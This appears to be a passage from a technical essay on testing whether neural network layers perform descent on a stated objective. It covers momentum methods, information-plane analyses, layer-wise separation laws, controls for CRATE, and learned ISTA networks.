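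The rotation does not meet even this loose standard at the origin. Bárta proves that if a system spirals into a fixed point, no suitable measure of distance exists around that point for any twice continuously differentiable function. At a fixed point, the Jacobian of a gradient system would be the product of a positive definite matrix and a symmetric one. Such products have only real eigenvalues, but the rotation's are complex (0.45 ± 0.78i). A smooth layer with complex eigenvalues at a fixed point is therefore not a gradient step in any geometry that extends smoothly to that point.

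### Good optimisers can raise the objective

Premise 2 fails for some well-known algorithms. The heavy-ball method adds a fraction β of the previous move to each gradient step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ν∇f(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

This example uses f(x) = ½x² with ν = 0.5 and β = 0.8, starting at rest at x = 1. The last column of the table is explained below.

| k | xₖ | f(xₖ) | xₖ² − 1.3xₖxₖ₋₁ + 0.8xₖ₋₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
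| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.400 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 0.011 | 0.320 |
| 3 | −0.595 | 0.177 | 0.256 |
| 4 | −0.654 | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| 5 | −0.374 | 0.070 | 0.164 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 0.001 | 0.131 |

At the third step, the point has built up enough speed to overshoot the minimum, so f rises from 0.011 to 0.177, and it rises again at the fourth step. The method still converges, and the swings shrink by about 11% per step on average.

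Plain gradient descent with the same step size would do better on such an easy function. Momentum is useful when a function is much steeper in some directions than in others, but its progress isn't monotone there either. *Non-monotone Behavior of the Heavy Ball Method* (2018) finds strong swings with the optimal settings on a quadratic whose curvature ranges from 1 to 10,000.

Convergence in the example depends on f being quadratic. Goujaud and colleagues constructed smooth, strongly convex functions of two variables on which heavy-ball cycles forever when given settings that would make it fast on quadratics. Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D*, prove that the method does not keep its speed advantage in general, even for functions of one variable. A rise in the objective may therefore be an overshoot on the way to convergence or the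 start of a cycle, and observing one layer is not enough to tell which.

The last column of the table contains a function of two successive iterates, which falls by exactly 20% at every step. A network unrolled from heavy-ball would have a connection reaching two layers back, and a fair test would use a function of two layers' representations. That function should come from the derivation, because an analyst who looks for one after J has failed will always find one, for the reason given above.

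Alternating minimisation causes a milder problem. Suppose the objective is (a − b)² + b², and the algorithm minimises it over b and then over a. Starting at a = b = 2, the terms are 0 and 4. Minimising over b gives b = 1, making the terms 1 and 1. Minimising over a then gives a = 1, making them 0 and 1. The total falls from 4 to 2 to 1, but minimising over b raised the first term from 0 to 1. In a layer with two halves, such as CRATE's, one half may likewise raise the other half's term even when nothing is wrong.

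CRATE has a weaker guarantee than this example, because its designers derived each half of a layer from a different part of the objective. Suppose the two parts are ½x² and ½(x − 2)². Their sum is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 1. A half-step from there that minimises only the first part moves x to 0 and raises the sum to 2. A rise after one half-layer is therefore weak evidence against the design, and a rise over the whole layer is stronger evidence.

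### Five claims and the tests they need

"The layers optimise the objective" can stand for at least five claims. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Test | How it can hold while the next one fails |
|---|---|---|
| The curve falls | Objective curve | The change of parameters lowers the value and the step raises it |
| Each step lowers the value under fixed parameters | Step test on held-out inputs | The layer shrinks and rotates the representation |
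| The update follows the gradient | Cosine, and symmetry of each half-step | An untrained layer does so equally well |
| Trained layers do so more than untrained or mismatched ones | The same measurements on control networks | The difference has no effect on the output |
| The network's performance depends on it | Alter the step and measure accuracy | |

The claims aren't in strict logical order. A network built on heavy-ball might satisfy the fifth claim even though heavy-ball fails the second. An update can also point exactly down the gradient and still overshoot. But evidence for one claim is often presented as evidence for another lower in the table.

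Controls can overturn a result that looks solid. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and Damai Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that this works like gradient descent, because the examples shift the model's internal outputs in a direction similar to fine-tuning on them. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with untrained models, which can't learn from a prompt. On four of five datasets, the cosine similarity between the two shifts was at least as high in the untrained model as in the trained one. On a sentiment task, for example, it was 0.09 untrained and 0.05 trained. A second measure, based on changes in attention patterns, supported the original claim better. The trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets, though only one gap was very large, at 0.31 trained and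 0.05 untrained.

Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original cosine that is easy to repeat when testing layers. Rescaling the output before subtracting the input makes unrelated updates look partly aligned. Let z be an input of length 1 and r a random update, perpendicular to z, with squared length 3. The output z + r has length 2, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (z + r)/2. The apparent update is then (r − z)/2, which points partly along −z. Because two unrelated random updates would both gain this −z component, their cosine would be ¼.

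The apparent update also has a cosine of ½ with −z, the direction that shortens the token. Since shortening tokens lowers Rᶜ, a random layer could seem to follow its gradient. Rescaling is fine for comparing J before and after a layer, but for the cosine one should use the original update or remove the component along each token from the gradient.

A mismatched control keeps the trained layer but evaluates its step with another layer's subspaces, or with random ones of the same dimensions. If Rᶜ falls just as much with the wrong subspaces, the layer is probably doing something generic, such as shrinking its input. If Rᶜ falls much more with the layer's own subspaces, that supports the designers' specific claim.

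The fifth claim needs an intervention, such as reversing the sign of the step. High accuracy alone is weak evidence that the layers take gradient steps. *PnP-ReG* (2022), a paper on image restoration, notes that an update field that isn't a gradient doesn't necessarily worsen results, since advanced optimisers deliberately alter the gradient. According to *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*, Salimans and Ho found that forcing an image-generating network to be an exact gradient reduces quality little or not at all. Networks in these fields can therefore perform well with or without the gradient property.

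The best evidence for a link between descent across layers and the quality of the final answer comes from Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*. During training, they required each layer to make progress, and the resulting networks gave better final answers than networks trained only on their last output. However, the requirement changed training as a whole, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of descent in the finished network.

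### What a trend over epochs can show

CRATE's derivation doesn't predict that a layer's objective will improve from epoch to epoch, so such an improvement doesn't further confirm the design. The attention step uses the same subspaces that appear in the layer's objective, so if the approximations in the derivation are good, a layer with random subspaces should already lower its own objective before training starts. Training then changes which function the layer lowers. Passing a step test at epoch zero therefore supports the derivation. If a layer passes only after training, that suggests the learned weights are responsible for the result.

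A reported trend must specify whether it concerns the level of the objective or its drop across the layers, because the level can get worse over the epochs while the drop grows. Even if the level improves at every layer, the first layer alone may be responsible, with later layers contributing less than before. Only step tests repeated at each checkpoint can show that the layers themselves have become better at lowering their objectives.

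Comparing the trend with accuracy is also risky. If the objective falls and accuracy rises at every step across ten checkpoints, their rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, is −1. The same would be true of accuracy and any other quantity that only falls during training. Comparing separate training runs at the same epoch gives better evidence, because time no longer drives both quantities. Timing within one run can still be evidence against a link. If accuracy climbs from 10% to 70% while the step test results stay unchanged, improved descent did not produce the gain.

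Training can even work against the objective in some layers. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer in which depth is continuous. It proves that the energy can rise exponentially towards the final layer after a single step of gradient descent on the training loss. This happens because the gradient of the loss can grow exponentially near the output, so training changes the last layers most. An average over all layers could hide this rise if the energy falls in earlier layers, so the trend over epochs should be reported for each layer separately.

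## Layer-by-layer trends in networks with no designed objective

Ordinary image classifiers and language models also show smooth layer-by-layer trends in several quantities, even though nobody derived their layers from an objective. Some of these trends emerge only during training, so they are easy to mistake for the effect of a designed objective.

### Class separation in ordinary classifiers

A classifier's last representation has to keep images of different classes apart. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how much each layer contributes to this. Let S_W be the average covariance of the representations within a class, and S_B the covariance of the class means. Their measure is

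D = Tr(S_W S_B⁺)

where S_B⁺, the pseudo-inverse, inverts S_B along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. D is small when each class forms a tight cluster far from the other clusters.

He and Su trained plain networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In the trained networks, each layer multiplied D by roughly the same factor ρ, so after l layers D was about ρˡ times its value for the raw images. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2% of its starting value by the last hidden layer.

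Before training, D could rise from layer to layer. The early layers reduced it first, and the later ones caught up. The constant factor began to appear around epoch 100 of 600 and became clearer after that. If the network's designers had derived its layers from D, a layer-by-epoch table would look like evidence that their design had worked.

D falls from the first layer to the last, as expected, because cross-entropy is lower when the classes are well separated at the output. The finding that each layer reduces D by the same factor is more surprising, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. He and Su report correlations between −0.997 and −1 for log D against the layer number, but a correlation can be close to −1 even when the steps are quite unequal, especially in short networks. If log D takes the values 0, −1, −2.5 and −4.5, the last step is twice as large as the first, and the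 correlation is still −0.989.

The law also has exceptions, many of which He and Su found themselves. It did not appear without batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity using the average and spread over a batch of examples. It held for the blocks of residual networks but not for their individual layers, and it did not seem to hold for the language model BERT. They also compared two networks with about the same training loss and accuracy. The one that followed the law had a test accuracy of 23.85%, compared with 19.67% for the other.

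Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, went further and wrote that "just as many networks" do not follow the law. They trained networks on handwritten digits while varying how nonlinear the layers were and how much noise the training contained. Noise could come from corrupted data, a high learning rate, small batches or dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. Most of the class separation occurred in the deepest layers when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, and in the shallow layers when nonlinearity was weak and noise was high. Between these extremes, the layers contributed equally, and these networks also had the highest test accuracy. Whether the fall is even can therefore depend on the learning rate, even when the architecture stays the same.

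Results also depend on how one measures separation. Shi and colleagues used the logarithm of Tr(S_W)/Tr(S_B) instead of He and Su's D. Suppose two equally large classes have means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each has a variance of 1 horizontally and 4 vertically. D is 1, because it excludes variance in the vertical direction, where the class means don't differ. Tr(S_W)/Tr(S_B) is 5. If a layer halves every vertical coordinate, D stays at 1 but the ratio falls to 2.

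In a purely linear network, where each layer only multiplies by a matrix, a layer can make progress as measured by the ratio of traces but none as measured by D. He and Su considered nonlinearity crucial to their law because linear maps leave D roughly unchanged. But *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the ratio of traces after training declines across layers at least as fast as a constant factor per layer.

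*How deep is deep enough?* (2018) examined deep belief networks, whose layers are trained one after another to model their input, without class labels. On handwritten digits, a measure of class separation still improved steadily for tens of layers. So a quantity can improve from layer to layer even when neither the architecture nor the training loss refers to it.

### Next-token prediction in language models

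Language models show a similar regularity. In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) fitted a linear regression to each layer's representations to predict the next token's index in the vocabulary, and recorded the share of variance left unexplained. Each layer reduced this share by a roughly constant factor in many models, including the transformers GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and also Mamba and RWKV, which aren't transformers. In Pythia-1B, whose public checkpoints cover 143,000 training steps, the pattern became apparent after about 8,000 steps. Before training, the unexplained share could increase from layer to layer.

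These curves are very straight, but the effect can be small. For GPT-1, the unexplained share is multiplied by about 0.993 at each layer, so it falls by only about 7% over the model's twelve layers. A vocabulary index is also a largely arbitrary number, so predicting it by linear regression is an odd way to measure how well a model predicts words. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) used a more direct method, applying the model's own output layer to its intermediate representations, and also found that predictions became more accurate with depth.

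When He and Su used the same representations to predict the current or previous token instead of the next one, the unexplained share grew with depth. An analyst who tested several natural functions and reported only those that fell could easily find an "objective" for these models. T5, which learned to fill in missing stretches of text, did not show this fall with depth for next-token prediction or for its own training task.

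### Residual blocks and the gradient of the training loss

The cosine between a layer's update and a gradient is a more demanding test than a falling curve, but ordinary networks can pass it too. Applying the earlier Taylor expansion block by block shows that, for small updates, the loss at the output of a residual network is approximately

loss at the first block's input + Σᵢ ⟨Fᵢ(hᵢ), ∇loss(hᵢ)⟩

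where Fᵢ(hᵢ) is the update that block i adds to its input hᵢ. Training lowers this total, and one way to do so is to make the inner products negative. Each block then moves its input downhill on the training loss, although nobody derived it as a gradient step.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with four residual architectures. The average cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block, which means descent under their sign convention, and it was more negative in the higher blocks, especially in the deeper architectures. They found the same on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They also followed the last group of blocks through training by attaching the classifier directly after each block. The cosine stayed negative in all four architectures, and the updates tended to grow relative to their inputs.

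For the last block of the 110-layer network, the cosine between the block's update and the gradient was about −0.1. The representation there has 4,096 entries, so a random update would typically have a cosine of magnitude 0.016 or so. The alignment is well above chance, but only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient.

Jastrzębski and colleagues then applied this last block another 20 times. They had to scale down its output to keep the representations from growing out of control. With scaling, the cosine stayed negative at every extra step and the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, although the test loss rose. The block had learned something like a repeatable descent step, at least near the representations it normally receives.

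Using one block in many positions from the start of training worked much worse. The network did worse on validation images than a 38-layer network with a similar number of parameters. Giving each use of the block its own normalisation largely fixed this and brought the test error to 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network.

A designed network trained on labels can acquire the same alignment with the training loss, and this can affect a test of its stated objective. Suppose a layer's update has a cosine of 0.1 with the descent direction of the training loss, and that direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the descent direction of the stated objective. If the update has no other relation to the stated objective, its cosine with that objective's descent direction will be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. In a representation with 75,264 entries, this is more than ten times the chance level, even though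 the design did not produce it. To check for this, one can remove the component of the objective's gradient that lies along the training loss gradient and recompute the cosine, which would drop to zero in this example.

### The information-plane dispute

The first large debate about tracking a quantity at every layer through training concerned mutual information, the number of bits one variable reveals about another. According to information bottleneck theory, a good representation T keeps information about the label Y and discards the rest of the information about the input X. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby applied this idea to ordinary networks in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They plotted each layer at each epoch on the information plane, which has I(X;T), the information about the input, on one axis and I(T;Y), the information about the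 label, on the other.

They saw two phases, according to Bernhard Geiger's review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020). The information about the label rose quickly at first, and then the information about the input slowly fell. They connected this second phase, called compression, with the ability to generalise to new data. If these findings had held up, ordinary training would have been lowering a well-defined function of each layer that nobody had specified.

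A common way to estimate I(X;T), the mutual information between the input and a layer's representation, is to divide each neuron's range of activity into bins and count how often each combination of bins occurs. In a network without randomness, the input determines the representation, so this estimate equals the entropy of the binned representation. Andrew Saxe and colleagues argued that the apparent compression came from combining bins with nonlinearities such as tanh, which flatten out at both ends.

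A single neuron can produce the effect. Suppose its input x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and its output is tanh(wx). The bins are 0.2 wide, with edges at multiples of 0.2. As training increases the weight w, the estimates change as follows.

| w | Outputs of tanh(wx) | Estimate for tanh | Estimate for ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ±0.05, ±0.10 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | ±0.46, ±0.76 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
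| 3 | ±0.995, ±1.000 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

For tanh, the binned information estimate rises and then falls, as in the two phases. It falls because the outputs crowd into the two outermost bins when w is large. The true information stays at 2 bits throughout, since the four inputs always produce four different outputs. With a ReLU, whose output has no upper limit, the estimate rises and does not fall.

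Geiger's review describes evidence against a link between compression and generalisation. Two linear networks showed no compression, although one generalised well and the other overfitted, while a badly overfitted tanh network did show compression.

The problem with the estimator isn't limited to tanh. When the input is continuous and the network has no randomness, the true I(X;T) is generally infinite, whatever the weights, so a finite estimate can't be tracking it. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that the binned estimate reflects the geometry of the representation, particularly how tightly its points cluster relative to the bin width. Clustering is a real change and may be worth measuring, but it is not a loss of information.

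This helps explain why later studies disagreed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) analysed one ReLU network with two kinds of bins and found more compression when the bins adapted to the neurons' activity. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes reports of compression even with linear activations, and a strong effect of bin size. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used an estimator that compresses the data first. The paper found no clear large-scale compression after the fitting phase in a classifier of handwritten digits, and suggested that there may be several fitting and compression phases.

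In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) avoided the infinite values by studying networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. The information is then finite, but estimating it still requires enough samples. They conclude that 10,000 images are enough for a layer of about ten neurons. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million possible patterns, so almost every image may produce its own pattern, and the estimate then approaches log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the true value. By this standard, many earlier results for binary and quantised networks are also unreliable.

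One study trained 375 networks and mostly analysed layers small enough to measure. Compression was common, with information about the input ending at least 25% below its highest value in a large majority of networks. But its relation to accuracy was inconsistent. The rank correlation between the final information and validation accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the architecture and the dataset. One suggested reason is that a representation can lose information either because the network has discarded irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn the task. Because the results come mostly from small layers, the question remains open for large modern networks.

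In the plotted examples, the information was highest at the first epoch. Random weights produce varied bit patterns in a binary network, so the information starts high and training can reduce it. In a network with continuous activity, small random weights put all the activity into a few bins, so the binned estimate has to rise before it can fall. Whether training seems to compress information therefore depends partly on how high the measured value was before training.

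CRATE's coding rate avoids part of this problem because it is an explicit function of the tokens and stays finite in a network without randomness. But its precision ε plays a role similar to bin width, so a reported trend should hold for several values of ε.

### A falling energy in Llama-3.1-8B

A more recent case concerns an energy that falls across the layers of a standard language model. In work from 2024, Core Francisco Park and colleagues placed words on the nodes of a graph, such as a grid, and gave the model a long sequence of words produced by a random walk between neighbours. The model's representations of the words came to reflect the layout of the graph, although the prompt never described it. An energy fell at the same time, and they suggested that energy minimisation produced the structure. This energy is

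E = Σ w_xy ‖z_x − z_y‖²

where z_x is the representation of word x and w_xy is the strength of the link between words x and y. It is low when neighbouring words have similar representations.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and split the energy into low-frequency components, which change gradually from one word to its neighbours, and high-frequency components, which change abruptly. After rescaling the representations at each layer to the same overall size, they found that total energy fell across layers while the energy of the lowest-frequency components rose.

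They argue that the fall in energy is a by-product of attention. In their account, attention mixes each word's representation with those of its neighbours in the graph, and repeated mixing gradually reduces the high-frequency components, which produces both the structure and the fall in energy. They argue against energy minimisation as the cause because it doesn't explain why the model would lower the energy, and because the energy stays above zero even though zero is easy to reach, for instance by giving every word the same representation. Their theory takes the attention patterns as given, but the four types it assumes account for more than 70% of the attention connections they found in real models.

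Their explanation is plausible, but the rise in the low-frequency components isn't enough to establish it, because ordinary gradient descent on the energy would also produce that rise after rescaling. Suppose a representation has a squared size of 1, split equally between a low-frequency component with an energy of 0.2 per unit of squared size and a high-frequency component with an energy of 1.5 per unit. They contribute 0.10 and 0.75 to the total energy. A gradient step of size 0.25 multiplies the low-frequency component by 0.9 and the high-frequency one by 0.25. After rescaling to the original size, they contribute 0.19 and 0.11. The total energy has fallen from 0.85 to 0.29, while the low-frequency contribution has nearly doubled. An energy above zero doesn't rule out descent either, since a finite number of steps needn't reach the minimum.

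The two accounts describe the same kind of update. The gradient of E with respect to z_x is 4 Σ_y w_xy (z_x − z_y). If d_x is the total strength of word x's links, then subtracting this gradient divided by 4d_x replaces z_x with the weighted average of its neighbours. Averaging over neighbours is therefore a gradient step on E, with a step size that differs from word to word. Yang and colleagues differ from Park and colleagues on why the layers make this update. Attention to related words can explain the update without any pressure to lower E.

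This is the most worrying of the examples for designed networks, because attention always computes weighted averages of its inputs. If a stated objective improves when similar tokens move closer together, an ordinary attention layer may pass both a step test and a cosine test against it. A derivation from that objective would then describe the layer correctly but give no reason to prefer the designed layer to a standard one.

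### Controls for a designed network

Untrained weights are the simplest control, and a study should use several random initialisations, because one may be unusual. But random and trained weights usually differ in size as well as arrangement, and the binary networks show how much a starting point can affect an apparent trend. Shuffling the entries of each trained weight matrix is a useful additional control, because it preserves their sizes but destroys the learned arrangement. If the shuffled layer lowers its objective as much as the trained one, the learned arrangement isn't responsible for the fall. In CRATE, both the layer and its objective should use the shuffled subspaces, since the derivation links the two.

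The mismatched control, which uses another layer's subspaces, can cover every pair of layers. For a twelve-layer CRATE network, one can run each layer as usual and measure the change in the coding rate Rᶜ with every layer's subspaces, which gives a 12 by 12 table with one row for each layer run. If each layer compresses towards its own subspaces, the largest fall in each row should be on the diagonal. If all the subspaces were interchangeable, this would happen by chance in about one row out of twelve. Each fall should be a percentage of its starting value, because some subspaces capture more of the tokens than others. Neighbouring layers may have learned similar subspaces, so a largest fall one place off the diagonal is weak evidence against the design, whereas an equally large fall with a distant layer's subspaces is strong evidence.

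One can also run a layer with another layer's weights, as Jastrzębski and colleagues did when they repeated their last block. Their experience suggests matching the scale of the representations first, because otherwise a failure may only mean that the inputs differed in scale from those the weights were trained on.

Training a standard network for comparison shows whether the trend appears without a designed objective. The two networks should have the same depth, width, training data and training loss. Their learning rate, batch size and dropout should also match, because Shi and colleagues shifted the work from deep to shallow layers by changing these alone. If the networks end up with very different accuracies, it is worth also comparing them at equal accuracy.

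A standard transformer lacks some of what the stated objective requires, such as the subspaces Uₖ in CRATE's objective. One can fit subspaces to the tokens of both CRATE and the standard transformer by the same procedure, using some images for fitting and others for measuring. Counting non-zero entries doesn't work for a standard transformer, because its layer outputs contain almost no exact zeros. The sum of absolute values can replace the count if all tokens are first rescaled to length 1. For a token with 384 entries, this sum is 1 when a single entry is non-zero and about 19.6 when all entries have equal magnitude.

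Suppose that, by such a common measure, the coding rate within subspaces falls by 20% per layer in the trained network with a designed objective, by 5% when its weights are shuffled, and by 18% in a standard transformer. Training would then account for most of the fall, and the design for little of it. If the rate fell by only 6% in the standard transformer, the design would be a much more plausible explanation, and the table of subspaces would show whether each layer needs its own subspaces.

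## How the training loss affects descent at intermediate layers

End-to-end training computes the loss from the last layer's output alone. It changes an intermediate layer's weights only to improve that final output, so it barely constrains how the value of the stated objective changes from one intermediate layer to the next.

A loss computed from the final output can be the same for a network that descends steadily and one that does not, in which case training on that loss does not favour either. In the earlier one-number Lasso, with A = 1, α = 1, y = 3 and ν = 0.5, the first three ISTA layers output 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Multiplying W₁, W₂ and θ in the second layer by 10 makes that layer output 15 and raises the Lasso there from 2.625 to 87. If W₂ in the third layer is also divided by 10, the third layer computes soft(0.5 · 3 + 0.05 · 15, 0.5), which is still 1.75. The final output is therefore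 unchanged, and so is every loss computed from it, even if that loss is the Lasso itself.

Steady descent must therefore come from something else, such as restrictions on the weights or a loss applied at intermediate depths. For example, the rescaling above is impossible in an architecture that forces W₂ to equal I − W₁A. These influences are easiest to study in learned ISTA, because its Lasso constants are fixed and the same function applies at every layer.

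### Training on known answers or on the Lasso itself

In supervised training, the network learns from known answers. Gregor and LeCun used sparse codes as the answers, and Chen and colleagues used true signals. Unsupervised training instead minimises the Lasso objective at the network's output, so it needs no known answers. Most researchers have chosen supervised training. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) lists 15 earlier unrolled networks, only two of which used the unsupervised loss.

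Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025), in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, compared supervised training on the true signal with unsupervised training on the Lasso value. They kept A and α fixed and trained only the step size of each layer, so every layer was an exact ISTA step on the same Lasso. Their networks had 120 layers and recovered signals with 300 entries, about 10% non-zero, from 210 noisy measurements. The supervised network recovered the signals more accurately than ISTA but did not minimise the Lasso. The unsupervised network reached nearly the same Lasso value and recovery error as ISTA in fewer layers.

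The supervised network stopped short of the minimum because the Lasso's penalty pulls its minimiser away from the true signal. The network's learned step sizes were large in the first 20 layers and small after that. A sufficiently small ISTA step still lowers the Lasso, so the later layers could each pass a step test while making almost no progress towards the minimum. A report of step tests should therefore give the size of each decrease and the remaining distance to the minimum, as well as the sign of the change.

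In the unsupervised network, the step sizes zigzagged around 2.1/L during the first 40 layers. This is more than twice the limit of 1/L that guarantees descent, but that limit covers the worst case. Ablin and colleagues show that a larger step is safe when the estimates before and after it have non-zero entries only in some set S of positions. L can then be replaced by L_S, the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA computed with only the columns of A that belong to S. For large random Gaussian matrices they give

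L_S / L ≈ ((1 + √(ζγ)) / (1 + √γ))²

where γ is the number of unknowns divided by the number of measurements, and ζ is the share of columns in S. With 300 unknowns, 210 measurements and 10% of the columns, the ratio is 0.39, so steps of up to about 2.5/L would be safe. Early estimates may have more non-zero entries than the true signal, so some of the steps could still raise the Lasso.

The settings available to unsupervised training include constant step sizes, so the best learned step sizes can't have a higher training loss than any constant one. This explains why unsupervised training does at least as well as ISTA at the final layer, but the argument doesn't cover earlier layers. However, Nagahisa and colleagues trained incrementally, starting with one layer and adding another after every 100 updates, so the loss applied to each layer's output at some stage. This schedule may partly explain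 the quick progress at intermediate depths.

A supervised loss doesn't always move a network away from its stated objective. Suppose the penalty counts non-zero entries instead of adding up their sizes. In the one-number example, the objective is then ½(x − 3)², plus 1 if x is not zero. Its minimum is at 3, the true signal, because every non-zero value gets the same penalty. Nagahisa and colleagues repeated their comparison with iterative hard thresholding, the counterpart of ISTA for this penalty. Both trained networks ended with lower objective values than the original algorithm, and the two networks recovered the signals about equally well.

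The counting penalty makes the objective nonconvex, so an algorithm can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Nagahisa and colleagues suggest that the larger learned steps helped both networks escape such minima. However, the supervised network's error rose well above that of the untrained algorithm when the test signals were far less sparse or the measurements far noisier than in training. The unsupervised network beat the untrained algorithm in most tested conditions.

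### When the last layers must become ISTA steps

Ablin and colleagues also asked what happens when the layers can learn more than step sizes. In their network, a layer computes

xₖ₊₁ = soft(xₖ − aWᵀ(Axₖ − y), bα)

The matrix W and the positive numbers a and b are learned separately for each layer. If aW = bA, the layer is an ISTA step of size b. Otherwise it moves in some other direction.

Their theorem concerns an infinite sequence of such layers. It assumes that the columns of A have length 1, that there are no duplicates among them, and that two further conditions hold:

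1. As the layer number grows, W, a and b approach fixed limits.
2. The output approaches a solution of the Lasso, uniformly over all measurements y for which the largest entry of Aᵀy has absolute value 1.

It follows that aW = bA in the limit, so if such a network converges to the Lasso solution, its last layers become ISTA with learned step sizes.

The proof starts from the fact that the limiting layer must leave every Lasso solution where it is. Let the j-th entry of a solution x be positive, and let Aⱼ and Wⱼ be the j-th columns of the two matrices. At a minimum of the Lasso, the gradient of the misfit exactly balances the penalty, so Aⱼᵀ(Ax − y) = −α. For the layer to leave this entry unchanged, aWⱼᵀ(Ax − y) must equal −bα. Combining the two gives

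(aWⱼ − bAⱼ)ᵀ(Ax − y) = 0

Now let y = Aⱼ + e, where e is a small vector perpendicular to Aⱼ. The solution's only non-zero entry is then 1 − α, at position j, and Ax − y = −αAⱼ − e. Setting e to zero shows that aWⱼ − bAⱼ is perpendicular to Aⱼ. Varying e shows that it is also perpendicular to every vector perpendicular to Aⱼ. It must therefore be zero, so aWⱼ = bAⱼ.

This argument holds only if there are measurements close to every column of A, in every direction around it. A network trained only on photographs of faces might never receive such inputs, so it could do well on its own data without meeting the second condition.

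The theorem also allows any finite number of early layers to raise the Lasso, provided that the later ones still bring the output to the solution. It doesn't cover a network of fixed depth that is accurate only at its last layer, because the second condition assumes that the output after k layers is close to the solution for every large k. For example, a ten-layer network could stay far from the solution for nine layers and reach it in the tenth without contradicting the theorem. An ISTA step of any size leaves the Lasso solutions unchanged, so the proof puts no upper limit on the step size b and therefore doesn't establish that each late layer lowers the Lasso.

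The predicted limit appears in at least one small network. Ablin and colleagues trained a 40-layer network to minimise the Lasso value, with 10 measurements and 20 unknowns, and found that the difference between aW and bA shrank towards zero in the deep layers. They also compared networks that learned only step sizes with networks that also learned W, using 64 measurements and 256 unknowns. They scaled the data so that the Lasso solution would be all zeros at α = 1. At α = 0.8, where solutions are very sparse, learning only the step sizes worked best. At α = 0.1, the networks that also learned W reached lower Lasso values. Departing from ISTA can therefore help a network of finite depth minimise the Lasso objective, even though ISTA's steps are derived from that objective.

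Chen and colleagues earlier proved a similar result for networks that converge to the true signal instead of the Lasso solution. If the outputs converge for all sufficiently sparse, bounded signals measured without noise, and the matrices W₂ stay bounded, then W₂ must approach I − W₁A and the threshold θ must approach zero. The one-number example shows why θ must approach zero. At the true signal x = 3, the misfit is zero and the layer computes soft(3, θ) = 3 − θ, so the estimate stays at 3 only if θ is zero. Chen and colleagues observed both limits in a trained 16-layer network.

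In an ISTA step, the threshold θ is the penalty weight α times the step size ν, so it goes to zero if either one does. Chen and colleagues describe their learned thresholds as following a path of Lasso problems with different penalties, which would mean that no single Lasso problem describes all the layers. Nagahisa and colleagues' supervised network learned only step sizes, so it couldn't change the penalty. It had to take small steps to stay near the true signal, and it did so after about 20 layers.

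### Learned ISTA with flat middle layers

Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, measured the Lasso objective at each layer of a ten-layer network whose free weights did not force every layer to reduce it. The network had to express greyscale photographs of 1,024 pixels as sparse combinations of 1,228 random patterns. For each photograph, they ran ISTA for 10,000 iterations to find a code close to the Lasso minimum, then trained the network to output that code.

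The first layer made substantial progress from its random starting point, but neither the distance to the target nor the Lasso objective changed much over the middle layers. The sum of absolute values, which the Lasso penalises, had almost the same distribution after the ninth layer as after the first. The last layer made most of the remaining progress, and its output was very close to the target. Hadou and colleagues infer that such a network could find the solution in just two layers.

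Most of the layers didn't lower the stated objective to any useful extent, even though the training target was that objective's minimiser. Training the layers incrementally, or one at a time, gave a similar pattern, so the schedule alone doesn't guarantee gradual progress. The restriction to step sizes may have mattered more in Nagahisa and colleagues' networks, because a layer that can only choose how far to move along the ISTA direction can't jump straight to the answer. Chen and colleagues reported interior outputs that improved gradually in networks with free matrices, but they trained on a different target and different data, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

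### A language model with high loss until its last layers

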